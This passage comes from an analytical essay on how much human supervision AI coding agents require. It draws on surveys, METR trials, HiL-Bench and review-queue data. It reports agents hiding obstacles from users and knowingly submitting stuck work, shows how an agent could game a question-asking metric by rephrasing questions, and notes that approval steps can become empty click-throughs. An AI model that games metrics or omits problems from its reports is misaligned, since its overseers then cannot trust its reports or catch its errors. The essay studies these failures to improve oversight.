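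This is consistent with users noticing a smaller share of the errors when the agent wrote the code, but it doesn't prove that handing over the work caused the extra vulnerabilities. Developers chose how to work, and those who left everything to the agent may have been less experienced or worked on different kinds of projects. For example, a new web application has more places where certain vulnerabilities can occur than a change to a calculation does.

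The way sessions are grouped could also produce part of the gap. Suppose an agent writes an insecure export function, and the developer notices and rewrites it. Her lines appear in the commit, so the session counts as collaborative, with no new vulnerability. If she doesn't notice, the insecure code stays, and the session goes into the group where the agent wrote nearly everything. Even if all developers started out working the same way, sessions with successful repairs would tend to end up in the collaborative group.

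Semgrep's findings also vary in seriousness. A third of the new ones came from a single rule, which flags automated build scripts that refer to outside code by a label the code's owner can later attach to different code. An agent that sets up many build scripts would trigger this rule often, whether or not anyone could exploit the result. To find out whether closer supervision prevents vulnerabilities, researchers would have to randomly assign similar developers and tasks to different ways of working.

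The last column of the table has the same ambiguity. When the agent wrote nearly all the committed code, users kept 65.0% of the lines it had produced, compared with 55.9% in collaborative sessions. The agent's code may have been better, but Baumann and colleagues caution that users may also have examined it less. People who notice fewer errors both make fewer corrections and delete less code.

In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 69% of developers agreed that line-by-line review couldn't keep up with the amount of code agents produce. Half said they sometimes approved code they didn't fully understand because rewriting it would take too long. Only 38% said they relied on automated tests or similar checks when reviewing an agent's code, even though a test that compares the exported totals with the originals would find the rounding error every time.

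### Combining checks

Adding another check helps only if it catches errors that the existing ones miss. In Anthropic's experiment, the classifier missed 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and the human testers refused six of those. Requiring approval from both a person and the classifier would have raised the share of dangerous commands caught from 89.0% to 89.6%. This result applies to people who review as quickly as the testers did. Anthropic still recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

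Checks at different moments should catch fewer of the same errors than checks at the same moment. Suppose a task involves four wrong assumptions that only the plan reveals and six defects that only the finished code reveals. A developer who notices half of the errors visible to her would catch two in the plan and three in the code, for a total of five. If she reviewed the plan twice and never looked at the code, she would catch at most four errors and probably only three.

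Developers who carefully review an agent's code may still approve its actions without close review. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 61% of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code often approved at least one type of action this way. The figure for the other developers was 67%, and the difference was not statistically significant. The habit of inspecting the exact changes to the code did seem to carry over to approvals. Developers who did this were less likely to skip close review for four of the seven types of action, including destructive commands and access to passwords or other secrets.

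Developers who knew about the risks didn't report closer review either. Of those who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of the others. The gap remained after the researchers accounted for how often and how long people had used agents. These figures are self-reported, and quick approval can be sensible for a harmless action. But developers who worked on safety-critical systems also reported more quick approval than others for six of the seven types of action.

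Only a fifth of the developers said they logged or audited what their agents did. For the rest, an action that leaves the code unchanged, such as sending a customer list to an outside service, may never come up in a review.

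## How much human time does supervision take?

A correction count treats quick and slow corrections alike. It also leaves out the time a developer spends writing the request, checking on the agent and reading its code, which can easily exceed the time she spends correcting it. To find out how much of her time an agent takes, we have to add up the time spent on all of these tasks, including corrections.

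### Adding up the minutes

For a single task, the account looks like this:

human time = specifying + monitoring + corrections × (regaining context + correcting) + final review + expected cost of missed errors

The time to regain context is how long she needs to remember what the agent was doing and see how far it has got. The expected time lost to missed errors is the chance that one gets through, multiplied by the time it would take to repair later. A 10% chance of a bug that takes two hours to find and fix adds 12 minutes. Any harm to customers would be additional and isn't measured in minutes.

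Suppose agents C and D each build the invoice export, which would take the developer four hours to build herself. Agent C needs one correction, but it writes 1,200 lines and changes code that other pages use, so she has to check those pages too. Agent D needs five short corrections, which keep it close to the existing export code, and it writes 200 lines.

| Minutes of human time | Agent C | Agent D |
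|---|---|---|
| Writing the request | 15 | 15 |
| Monitoring | 5 | 15 |
| Corrections | 1 × 10 = 10 | 5 × 4 = 20 |
| Final review | 90 | 30 |
| Expected cost of missed errors | 10% × 120 = 12 | 5% × 120 = 6 |
| Total | 132 | 86 |

Agent D takes 46 minutes less of her time despite needing five times as many corrections. The review times are invented, but a large gap is realistic. *ParallelPilot* (Long, Shi et al., 2026) cites estimates that a focused person reads 20 to 40 lines of code a minute, while agents write 140 to 200. At that reading speed, just reading agent C's code once would take 30 to 60 minutes.

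The developer could skim agent C's code in 30 minutes instead of 90. Agent C would then take less of her time than agent D, unless skimming raised the chance of a missed error above about 22%. She can't easily tell whether it would.

### When is it faster to do the work oneself?

Delegating saves time if the total is less than the time she would need alone. If the agent always finishes in the end, the break-even number of corrections is:

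break-even corrections = (time to do it alone − all costs other than corrections) / time per correction

Agent D takes 66 minutes of her time apart from corrections, and each correction takes four minutes, so she would still save time with 43 corrections. With agent C, she would save time only if it needed 11 or fewer. If she could do the job alone in 90 minutes, agent D would save her time only if it needed fewer than six corrections, and agent C would take more of her time than that even if it needed none.

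Sometimes the agent fails and she has to do the job herself after all. Call the time she spends on the agent O, her own time for the job H, and the agent's chance of success p. Her expected time is then O + (1 − p)H, which is less than H only if:

p > O / H

If she spends 86 minutes on the agent and the job would take her four hours to do herself, the agent has to succeed more than 36% of the time for delegation to save her time. For the 90-minute job, it has to succeed about 96% of the time. The agent can therefore fail more often on longer jobs and still save her time, provided that supervision time grows more slowly than the length of the job. But agents also fail more often on longer jobs, so delegation may be most worthwhile for jobs of intermediate length.

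### Try, review and redo

OpenAI used a version of this calculation for office work of many kinds. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, collected 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, including law, nursing and engineering. Professionals with an average of 14 years of experience wrote the tasks, and others judged models' work against a human expert's without knowing which was which. For a subset of 220 tasks, the researchers also estimated how much time a model would save someone who tries it, reviews the output, and redoes the whole task if the output isn't good enough:

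expected time = M + R + (1 − w) × H

M is the model's running time, R the time to review its output, H the time a person needs for the task, and w the share of tasks on which graders preferred the model's work to the human's. If the person makes up to n attempts with the model before taking over, this becomes:

expected time = (M + R) × (1 − (1 − w)ⁿ) / w + (1 − w)ⁿ × H

On average, the tasks took people 404 minutes and the reviews took 109. The table shows how many times faster a person would be with each model than without it. A figure below 1 means the model slows the person down.

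| Model | Win rate | Ignoring review | One attempt | Unlimited attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 327 | 0.87 | 0.46 |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 186 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| o3 | 35.2% | 161 | 1.08 | 1.28 |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 90 | 1.12 | 1.39 |

GPT-5 produced its work 90 times as fast as a person, but review and rework reduced the speed gain to 12%. An attempt takes M minutes for the model to produce and R minutes for a person to review. With probability w, the result is acceptable and saves the H minutes a person would have needed to do the task. An attempt therefore saves time on average only if w exceeds (M + R)/H, which is about 27% here. GPT-4o's success rate was below that threshold, so each further attempt added more time than it saved on average.

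Much better models have replaced all four, so the table is mainly of historical interest. But by the same formula, as long as review takes 109 minutes, even a model that always won would make the person only 3.7 times as fast. Beyond that point, improving the model's work saves time only if it also makes the work quicker to check.

In some ways, the calculation overstates the human time needed. It assumes the person starts from scratch whenever the model's work loses the comparison, but when experts re-examined the tasks GPT-5 had lost, they most often rated its work acceptable but weaker than the human's. Fixing it would probably have taken far less than 404 minutes. Patwardhan and colleagues add that a second attempt should go better than the first, because the person can adjust the instructions. But the formula leaves out the time spent writing the request and any errors that slip through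 review. Experts judged about 3% of GPT-5's losing outputs catastrophic, meaning they would have been harmful or dangerously wrong if used.

### What the trials of developers measured

GDPval calculates time savings with a formula, whereas METR timed developers at work. In a randomized trial published in July 2025, METR found that experienced open-source developers took 19% longer when they could use AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). The developers used early-2025 tools and worked on their own repositories, where they needed little help to begin with.

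METR started a second trial that August with 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first. The developers listed the tasks they planned to do, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. METR (2026) reported in a February update that AI shortened tasks by 18% for the returning developers and by 4% for the new ones, but both confidence intervals include zero. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalysed the data and estimated a 6% speedup overall and 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially.

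METR considers its new estimates unreliable, and probably too low. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half of their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of the participants said they had held back tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting jobs that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it. A drop in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably also changed who took part.

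Time on a task was also hard to measure in the second trial, because some developers worked on something else while the agent ran and found it hard to report how long each task had taken. Suppose an agent takes an hour to build the export, and the developer spends 15 minutes of that hour on it and 45 on another job. A trial that records the full hour would overstate the time she spent supervising by a factor of four.

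In a separate analysis, METR (2026) tried to count only the human's time, using 5,305 Claude Code transcripts from seven of its technical staff in January 2026. It divided the day into ten-minute windows and counted each window in which the person typed at least one message. A window counted only once, even if the person was working with several agents. A language model then estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed to do the same work without AI. This estimate was about 1.5 to 13 times the counted time, depending on the person.

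METR calls these ratios soft upper bounds. The model's estimates were typically off by a factor of two or three when checked against 34 human estimates, and were more often too high than too low. People also used the agent for work they would otherwise have skipped. In one transcript, a person typed two messages and got an evaluation of 23 software tools. METR's model estimated that this work would take a person 785 minutes, a 196-fold time saving, but it is unclear whether anyone would have spent those 13 hours without the agent.

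The ten-minute windows can overstate or understate the human time in the ratio. Three quick approvals half an hour apart count as 30 minutes, while 40 minutes of silently reading code after one message count as ten. The method is therefore most likely to miss time spent on heavy review.

People with high ratios didn't necessarily work short days. The person with the highest ratio, nearly 12, used Claude Code for an average of 11.3 hours a day over 26 days. He apparently put the time he saved into more projects. In May 2026, METR reported a survey in which 349 technical workers estimated how much AI had changed the value of their work. The median estimates were that AI had multiplied it by 1.4 to 2, well below most of the time savings in the transcripts, though METR is sceptical of self-reports as well.

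### Minutes per hundred lines

Recorded sessions offer another way to compare costs. In the SWE-chat collection, Baumann and colleagues divided the length of each session by the number of lines of code that the developer finally committed:

| Who wrote the committed code | Median minutes per 100 lines | Median model cost per 100 lines |
|---|---|---|
| Agent wrote at least 99% | 10.7 | $2.71 |
| Agent and human both wrote some | 5.5 | $0.92 |
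| Human wrote all of it | 7.6 | $1.33 |

Sessions in which the agent wrote nearly everything took about twice as long per line as collaborative ones. Users also put more effort into prompting in those sessions, so handing over the writing didn't free them from work during the session.

For 300 lines of code, the medians imply about 32 minutes when the agent writes nearly everything and 16.5 minutes when the developer and agent both contribute. These figures leave out the developer's work before and after the session, so having the agent write nearly everything may still have saved time overall. Collaborating took longer if the developer spent more than about 16 minutes writing her share in her own editor. The human-only figure is even less complete, since it covers the time spent asking the agent questions and may include none of the time spent writing the code.

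These are also minutes of session time, which includes the agent's running time. A developer who goes to lunch during a 30-minute run adds 30 minutes to the session and perhaps one minute to her own workload.

### When the reviewer is someone else

In a company, a colleague often reviews the finished code, and the session log doesn't include that colleague's time. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, Hao He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer, and the company reached it in the tenth month.

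The total number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, but the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The company coped mostly by having software do more of the reviewing:

| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with written comments | 39% | 21% |
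| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The number of pull requests tripled and the share that no human reviewed rose from 11% to 32%, so the number of unreviewed pull requests grew roughly ninefold. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but approved about twice as many as before without comment. Reviewers seem to have had a fixed amount of time for careful reading, with or without AI-written code.

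Pull requests that the company labelled as AI-written took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merge than other pull requests by the same author in the same month, after adjusting for size. They drew about 9% more human comments but no more rounds of revision. The 20% is elapsed time, much of which may be time in a queue, so reviewers didn't necessarily spend 20% longer reading.

The share of changes that developers later reversed didn't rise, which is mildly reassuring about the harm from missed errors. But Hao He and colleagues warn that many defects, outages and maintenance problems don't lead to reversals. If the unreviewed code proves hard to maintain, extra maintenance in later years will use up some of the review time the company saved.

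### How many agents can one person supervise?

If an agent needs attention only now and then, its user can supervise others in between. Researchers in robotics worked out the basic arithmetic more than 20 years ago. In 2003, Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, defined neglect time as how long a robot can go without attention before its performance drops below an acceptable level. They called the human work needed to get it going again interaction effort, which can be measured roughly in minutes. The share of a person's time that one robot takes up is then:

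attention demand = interaction effort / (interaction effort + neglect time)

Fan-out, the number of robots one person can operate at once, is the inverse:

fan-out = (interaction effort + neglect time) / interaction effort

Suppose a coding agent works well for 20 minutes unattended and then needs four minutes of attention. It takes up 4/24, or one sixth, of a developer's time, so she can supervise at most six such agents.

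Neglect time can be much shorter than running time. An agent that misreads the task after 20 minutes and continues for another two hours has a neglect time of 20 minutes. Olsen and Goodrich describe a robot that looks effective as it speeds toward its target and into a dead end. They also found that users often stepped in before a robot had detected a problem, and suggest that users who don't trust a robot will step in sooner. The neglect time logged for the same robot would therefore be shorter with a less trusting user.

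A higher fan-out doesn't always mean more work gets done. If the agent worked half as fast, it might run for 40 minutes between interventions, and the fan-out would rise from six to 11. But the developer could still restart only 15 agents an hour, at four minutes each, and each restart would produce the same work as before. To get more done, she needs agents that accomplish more per minute of her attention.

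Detailed instructions can lengthen the neglect time, but writing them also takes effort. Olsen and Goodrich imagine a robot that runs for a long time if its user first describes the world in formal logic, but writing that description takes so long that she would have been better off with a simpler robot. The METR employee with the highest time savings wrote detailed plans and instructions for checking the results, and his agents then sometimes ran for one to three hours or more. This suggests the effort can be worthwhile with coding agents, though he is only one person.

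The time a person spends thinking about a robot is hard to observe, so Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, measured how long robots stay active and how many a person can run, then calculated the interaction effort from those. The same approach could reveal unobserved supervision time in coding. If agents run for 20 minutes unattended and a developer can keep only four running, the formula implies that each one takes about 6.7 minutes of her attention per cycle, even if she types for only one minute.

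### Why the real number is lower

The limit of six assumes that each agent needs attention just as the developer finishes with another. Wijesoma, Acosta Calderon and colleagues criticised this assumption in *On the Redefinition of Fan Out Metric for Human Robot Interactions* (2010) and pointed out that the formula also ignores false alarms.

Suppose the agents still run for 20 minutes and need four minutes of attention on average, but both times vary randomly. A standard queueing model, originally for one mechanic looking after several machines, gives these averages:

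| Agents | Share of time the developer is busy | Wait before she responds | Agents working at any moment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17% | 0 minutes | 0.8 |
| 3 | 47% | 1.5 minutes | 2.4 |
| 6 | 81% | 5.7 minutes | 4.0 |
| 10 | 98% | 17 minutes | 4.9 |

Going from six agents to ten adds less than one working agent, triples the wait, and leaves the developer almost no time for anything else.

Switching between tasks lowers the limit further. If she needs two extra minutes each time to remember what an agent was doing, the interaction effort rises from four minutes to six and the fan-out falls from 6 to 4.3. Final review has an even larger effect. If a task has three 20-minute runs, each followed by four minutes of her attention, and ends with a 30-minute review, the agent works for 60 minutes and she works for 42. The fan-out is then 102/42, or about 2.4.

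The order in which a person answers agents' questions also matters. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, model several agents that share one person, who is available only some of the time and can answer one question at a time. The model assigns separate penalties to interrupting the person, the time the person spends answering, each period that a task remains unfinished, and an agent's own search for the answer. An agent that finds the answer first can withdraw its question, and the model then applies the penalty for interrupting but not the one for answering.

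In this model, an agent with other work to do can be better off asking early. Suppose an agent needs to know which time zone a sales report should use and has 15 minutes of unrelated work left. If it asks now and the developer answers within 15 minutes, it loses no time, whereas asking after the other work is done would leave it idle until she replies. The log would contain one question in either case.

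Wang and colleagues also prove that no rule that looks at each agent separately can always choose the best question to answer first. Their method estimates how much each pair of tasks would delay one another. In 864 simulated cases with three or four tasks, it cut total costs by 18% to 31% on average compared with three common rules for when to ask. The simulations assume that the person's answers are always right and that the system knows how likely a search is to succeed, so the reduction could be smaller in practice.

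Developers who run agents in parallel seem to usually run well under six at once. Long and colleagues interviewed 14 experienced users at Microsoft's research organisation, and eight of them usually ran three sessions at once. They estimated that they did 45% of their coding with parallel sessions. Even the METR employee, who often had more than ten terminal windows open, averaged 2.3 main agents at a time, while his six colleagues averaged between 1.05 and 1.5.

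All 14 developers whom Long and colleagues interviewed described extra work coordinating and monitoring the sessions. They often found that one agent had been waiting for an answer while they were busy with another. One developer could no longer remember or find what they had told an agent in the first window. Another let agents work on overlapping parts of the same project, and reconciling the results took longer than doing the jobs one after the other would have.

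Minutes may also understate how tiring supervision is. Axios' *Office workers drive OpenAI's Codex growth* (2026) reports that a growing number of heavy users feel mentally exhausted from supervising several fast-moving agents. An hour of switching between five agents could therefore tire a developer more than an hour of reviewing one, and none of the accounts above would show the difference.

Better tools can reduce some of the work of supervision. Long and colleagues built a dashboard that plans which tasks can run side by side, summarises each session and flags agents that are waiting for input. Sixteen developers tried short coding tasks with and without it. With it, they completed tasks at a 63% higher rate and supervised one more agent at peak, but they didn't feel significantly more in control or more successful at redirecting the agents. The dashboard helped developers find the agent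 that needed attention more quickly, but they still had to read its code to decide what to tell it.

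## What happens when fewer interventions becomes the target?

A manager who wants to spend less on supervision could set a target for interventions per task, and an AI company could train its agents to need fewer of them. The count would fall if the agents became more capable, but also if they stopped asking questions, left problems out of their reports, or got easier work.

### Why guessing beats asking

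Suppose an agent doesn't know whether the invoice export should include unpaid invoices. If it asks, the developer has to answer, which counts as one intervention. If it guesses, she steps in only when the guess is wrong and she notices:

expected interventions from guessing = chance the guess is wrong × chance she notices

When an agent is unsure what a user wants, asking counts as one intervention. Guessing leads to an intervention only if the guess is wrong and the user notices, so the expected number is never more than one. If the agent is wrong half the time and the user notices every mistake, guessing leads to 0.5 interventions on average. If the user notices only half of the mistakes, the average falls to 0.25. An agent trained purely to minimise interventions would therefore learn not to ask, even when an answer takes ten seconds and a wrong guess wastes an afternoon.

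An agent can lower its correction count without intending to deceive anyone. If it fails to mention obstacles, as OpenAI's GPT-6.2 models sometimes did in tests, users will object less.

One remedy is to count a correction as worse than an answer. In the example where the agent is wrong half the time and the developer notices half of the mistakes, a correction would have to count more than four times as much as an answer for asking to give the better score. Users who check the work less notice fewer mistakes, so the penalty would have to be larger for them.

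Giving an agent easier work can lower the average number of interventions per task without any change in the agent. Suppose easy tasks need 0.5 interventions on average and hard ones need 4. A team that gives its agent equal numbers of both will average 2.25 per task. After a few bad experiences with hard tasks, the team might reasonably keep most of them for people. If 90% of the agent's tasks are then easy, the average falls to 0.85, a drop of more than 60%.

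### What happened with self-driving cars

California has already tried judging machines by how often people take over from them. Its Department of Motor Vehicles required companies testing self-driving cars to report their miles driven and disengagements every year. A disengagement was when the car left autonomous mode because the technology had failed or the test driver had to take control for safety. The press used these reports to rank the companies by miles per disengagement.

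In the filings for 2019, Baidu ranked first with 18,050 miles per disengagement, up from about 206 the year before. Waymo had 13,219. But Baidu drove only 108,300 miles, with six disengagements, while Waymo drove about 1.45 million miles, with 110. At Waymo's rate, Baidu would have averaged about eight disengagements over the distance it drove, so chance alone could explain its lead.

The rates were also not comparable because companies chose where to test, and a mile on a wide suburban road is easier than a mile in central San Francisco. Companies also had to judge which takeovers had been necessary for safety. If a driver took control near a school as a precaution, one company might report it and another might leave it out because it decided the car would have coped. In 2020 Kyle Vogt, a co-founder of the self-driving company Cruise, publicly called it a myth that these figures show whether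 a car is ready for public use, although Cruise ranked near the top.

A target could also have made testing less safe, since a driver who wants to keep the number of takeovers down may wait too long before taking the wheel. In 2025 the department proposed rules that would require companies to report more specific events, such as cars that stop and block traffic. Those are harder to explain away than a driver's decision to take over, and reporting them gives the driver no reason to delay a takeover.

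### Scoring the questions an agent asks

One proposed remedy for AI agents is to reward good questions and penalise both asking needless questions and failing to ask necessary ones. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) does this with 300 tasks, half software changes and half database queries. The paper points out that most benchmarks score an agent that correctly guesses a missing requirement the same as one that asks about it.

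Annotators put three to five "blockers" into each task. A blocker is a gap, ambiguity or contradiction that the agent can't resolve by searching or guessing. One database task, for example, asks for the number of "quick pit stops" without defining "quick". The agent can send questions to a simulated user, which answers those that target a blocker and replies "irrelevant question" to the rest.

The benchmark's main score, Ask-F1, combines two rates:

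precision = relevant questions / all questions asked

recall = blockers resolved / all blockers

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

An agent that asks 50 questions, only four of them relevant, and resolves four of five blockers has a recall of 80% but a precision of 8%, so its Ask-F1 is 14.5%. If it had resolved the same four blockers with only five questions, its Ask-F1 would have been 80%. An agent that never asks has a recall of zero, so its Ask-F1 is also zero.

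The first results, from April 2026, were poor. The two "solved" columns show how often at least one of three attempts succeeded, first with all the missing information supplied and then with the agent having to ask for it:

| Model | Type of task | Solved, information supplied | Solved, agent must ask | Recall | Precision | Ask-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Database | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% | 32.1% |
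| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Database | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% | 44.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Database | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% | 57.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | Software | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% | 52.3% | 35.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Software | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% | 47.5% | 41.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Software | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% | 26.3% | 29.9% |

The fall in solved tasks makes the agents look worse at asking than they were, because a single unresolved blocker fails a task. An agent with an independent 60% chance of resolving each of four blockers would resolve all four in 13% of attempts.

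The models also failed in different ways. GPT-5.4 seldom asked and carried on with wrong assumptions. Claude Opus 4.6 was better at recognising trouble but often did nothing about it. In 45% of the cases that Trinh and colleagues classed as alignment failures, it acknowledged in its reasoning that it was stuck but submitted its work anyway. Both habits would improve a model's score if the score were based only on the number of interventions.

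Most of the gaps became apparent only during the work. When Opus 4.6 had the task description but couldn't inspect the database, its recall fell from 61% to 11%. Agents required to ask all their questions at the start would therefore have missed most of the blockers in these tasks.

Newer models do much better. Muse Wonder 1.0 led Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* ranking in early December 2026 with a score of about 80%, followed by Claude Fable 5.2 with 77%. GPT-6 Astra had 65% and Opus 4.6 had 38%. Opus 4.6 had solved only 24% in the April results, so the test conditions have probably changed, and comparisons between models are safer within the current ranking.

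That ranking appears to be based on tasks solved, not Ask-F1. If so, it has no penalty for needless questions, and an agent could reach the top while asking 50 per task.

### Can an agent game Ask-F1?

Ask-F1 penalises irrelevant questions, but its formula counts a second question about the same blocker as relevant. An agent can therefore game the metric by asking too many questions, which Trinh and colleagues say its structure prevents. Suppose a task has four blockers, and an agent asks six questions, three of which resolve a blocker each. Its precision is 50%, its recall is 75% and its Ask-F1 is 60%. If it then rephrases one of its useful questions six times, its precision and its Ask-F1 both rise to 75%. The user has answered twice as many questions, but no more blockers have been resolved.

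The formula also doesn't account for when the agent asks. An agent that asks about the file format after building the whole export gets the same credit as one that asks first, unless it then fails the task. Every task has at least three blockers, so the benchmark can't show whether an agent would ask unnecessary questions when the instructions are complete.

Trinh and colleagues trained Qwen3 32B with a version of the score that closed the loophole for repeated questions. The model earned 0.3 points for a question that targeted a blocker and lost 0.1 for an irrelevant or repeated one. It also earned a final reward equal to the share of blockers it had found. After training on 120 tasks of one type, the model asked better questions and solved more of the 30 tasks held back for testing. Training on database tasks also improved its questions on software tasks, and vice versa, which suggests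 that it had learned something more general than the typical gaps in one type of task.

These rewards set a value on the user's attention. In a task with four blockers, finding one earns 0.3 points plus another 0.25 at the end, and a wasted question loses 0.1. Asking a question therefore raises the expected reward if it has more than about a 15% chance of hitting a blocker. That threshold may suit a developer with a single agent, but one supervising five would probably want a much higher penalty for wasted questions.

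### Should agents be uninterrupted or steerable?

Ask-F1 treats the user as a source of missing facts, but she may also want to change the agent's direction. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position: Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* that researchers have concentrated too much on what agents can do alone. One quality they want instead is steerability. A steerable agent recognises the decisions that matter, shows them to the user while she can still change the outcome, and handles the small steps itself. For the invoice export, it might let her choose between a CSV file and a formatted spreadsheet, but it wouldn't ask her what to name a variable.

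To measure steerability, an evaluator would let a user intervene at one of these decision points and compare what the agent does next with a reference run that shows the change the user wanted. The score is the average similarity over many interventions. If the user switches the export to CSV and the agent also redesigns the page, the score falls. Giving the user five chances to intervene instead of one doesn't lower the score, although the other four would count against the agent under HITL load.

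The proposal would be hard to carry out. Someone would have to write a reference run for every intervention and decide how to compare two runs when many different edits would satisfy the user. The formula also leaves out the user's attention, so an agent could offer her dozens of choices without penalty. Wang and colleagues do want researchers to measure how often a user has to intervene, but only as one of several measures, including how much effort it takes her to judge the result.

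The best argument for pursuing fewer interventions is that human attention is limited. A developer who has to respond every few minutes can't concentrate on anything else, and an agent that waits for answers can't work overnight. Fewer requests might also improve supervision, since the testers in Anthropic's experiment refused fewer dangerous commands after they had seen many requests. Fewer interventions can also coincide with better work, as when Anthropic's staff intervened less often while their agent's success rate on hard tasks rose.

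Some people expect AI to take over coding altogether, which would make research on collaboration a short-lived concern. Wang and colleagues reply that human effort would move to specifying and evaluating the work, because many decisions depend on taste or on information that only particular people have. Their argument is convincing for a choice between two page designs, but less so for corrections of broken code or ignored instructions, which a good enough agent wouldn't need.

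They also answer the objection that researchers should improve capabilities first and leave interaction to product teams. They argue that better collaborators will not emerge automatically as capabilities improve, and point to ChatGPT, which became good at conversation because OpenAI trained it on human preferences. The newer HiL-Bench scores fit either view. Models may have become better at asking questions because they are more capable in general, or because companies have started training them to ask.

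Separating the kinds of intervention resolves much of this disagreement. A developer gains little from clicking "allow" on a harmless command or pointing out the same bug twice, so an agent that spares her both is better. If the agent also stops letting her choose the file format, the number of interventions falls again, but she loses a decision she may have wanted to make.

### When more human involvement looks better

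Companies usually want to show that their agents need little help, but when they assess whether their AI has become dangerous, a lot of human involvement is reassuring. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) considers how far AI has automated AI research as part of assessing the risk of losing control. It finds no significant end-to-end acceleration and says that some parts of the research are being automated but humans remain involved. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026), AI wrote most of Google DeepMind's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute.

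That figure is hard to interpret without a strict definition of steering, which could mean anything from typing one sentence to rewriting half the code. As a share of code changes, it also doesn't measure how long the steering takes. If an engineer's steering time falls from an hour per change to five minutes, she can get through 12 times as many changes, but the share she steers is still 100%. If a company requires a person to steer every change, the figure will stay high however capable its agents become.

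The 88% is therefore weak evidence about the speed of research. Decrypt also reports that Google DeepMind's internal index of AI capability had risen at a steady rate, which is more direct evidence.

A few weeks later, the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, seemed to give AI more credit. *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) summarises a Financial Times interview in which he called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the quality and fast release of the Gemini 4 models. He did not claim that the process runs on its own. Both accounts can be true, because AI can speed up research considerably while people still steer most of the changes.

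A company that wants to release a model has a reason to count any human contribution as steering, just as a company that sells agents has a reason to count as few interventions as possible. Regulators who rely on either number should define what counts before the company collects the data, and also ask how much time people spent.

### Certificates for autonomy

Feng and colleagues propose that an independent body issue autonomy certificates, from which other developers and agents could learn how an agent behaves. Before a company connected a purchasing agent to its payment system, for example, it could check whether the agent works alone or waits for approval. Feng and colleagues expect certificates to help people assess risk, design safety rules, and build systems in which several agents work together.

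Because a certificate would describe the user's role, an agent couldn't get a different one just by consulting the user less often. But a developer who wanted the agent to look closely supervised could add an approval step that users click through. Feng and colleagues define a user as a human or an AI, so the "approver" of a certified agent might be another program. A company that cares about human oversight would need to know whether a person approves the agent's actions.

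### Should the law require approval of every action?

Anthropic advises against such a requirement, arguing that it would create friction without necessarily making agents safer. It argues that regulators should focus on whether people can monitor an agent and intervene. Its main evidence is that experienced users move away from approving each action. Anthropic sells agents and would benefit from looser rules, but most people in its own test approved dangerous commands, which supports the same conclusion.

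Its data also suggest a narrower rule that requires approval only for irreversible actions. Anthropic had Claude examine nearly a million tool calls from agents that customers had built on its models. About 73% appeared to have a human involved in some way, and only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. At that rate, an agent that takes 1,000 actions would produce about eight approval requests instead of 1,000, few enough for a person to read carefully.

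Claude made these estimates by judging each call in isolation, so it could have missed harm that builds up over many small steps. A narrower rule also needs a way to identify irreversible actions, and if that check fails, the agent won't ask for approval. Nearly half of the calls came from software engineering, where people can test the result before releasing it. Anthropic acknowledges that the move away from approvals may be slower in fields where checking the work takes as much expertise as doing it.

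Some products already let users set different rules for different actions. In Anthropic's Claude apps, users can always allow an action, require approval for it, or block it. A user can therefore let the agent read her calendar without asking while restricting other actions.

Supporters of mandatory approval can argue that it leaves a clear record of responsibility. If an agent deletes a customer database, the log shows who allowed it and when. Without an approval step, the user, the agent's developer and the company that trained the model can each blame the others. Feng and colleagues note that accountability becomes harder to trace as AI acts more autonomously. For high-stakes work where a lack of human involvement could have legal consequences, they recommend agents that act only when the user tells them to.

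Mandatory approval is also easier to enforce. An inspector can check a log to see whether someone approved each action. To find out whether people were really able to intervene, she would have to test them, for instance by planting a dangerous command and seeing whether anyone stops it.

But the log shows only who clicked "allow", not whether they understood the request. If the prompt contained a single line of code and was the fiftieth that hour, the rule would mostly determine which employee gets blamed. A more useful record would include what the person saw, how long they looked at it and what they could have done instead. A company can also skip approvals and log every action the agent takes, which would show what happened but not who agreed to it. Requiring both the log and a named person's approval makes sense for the few actions that nobody can undo.
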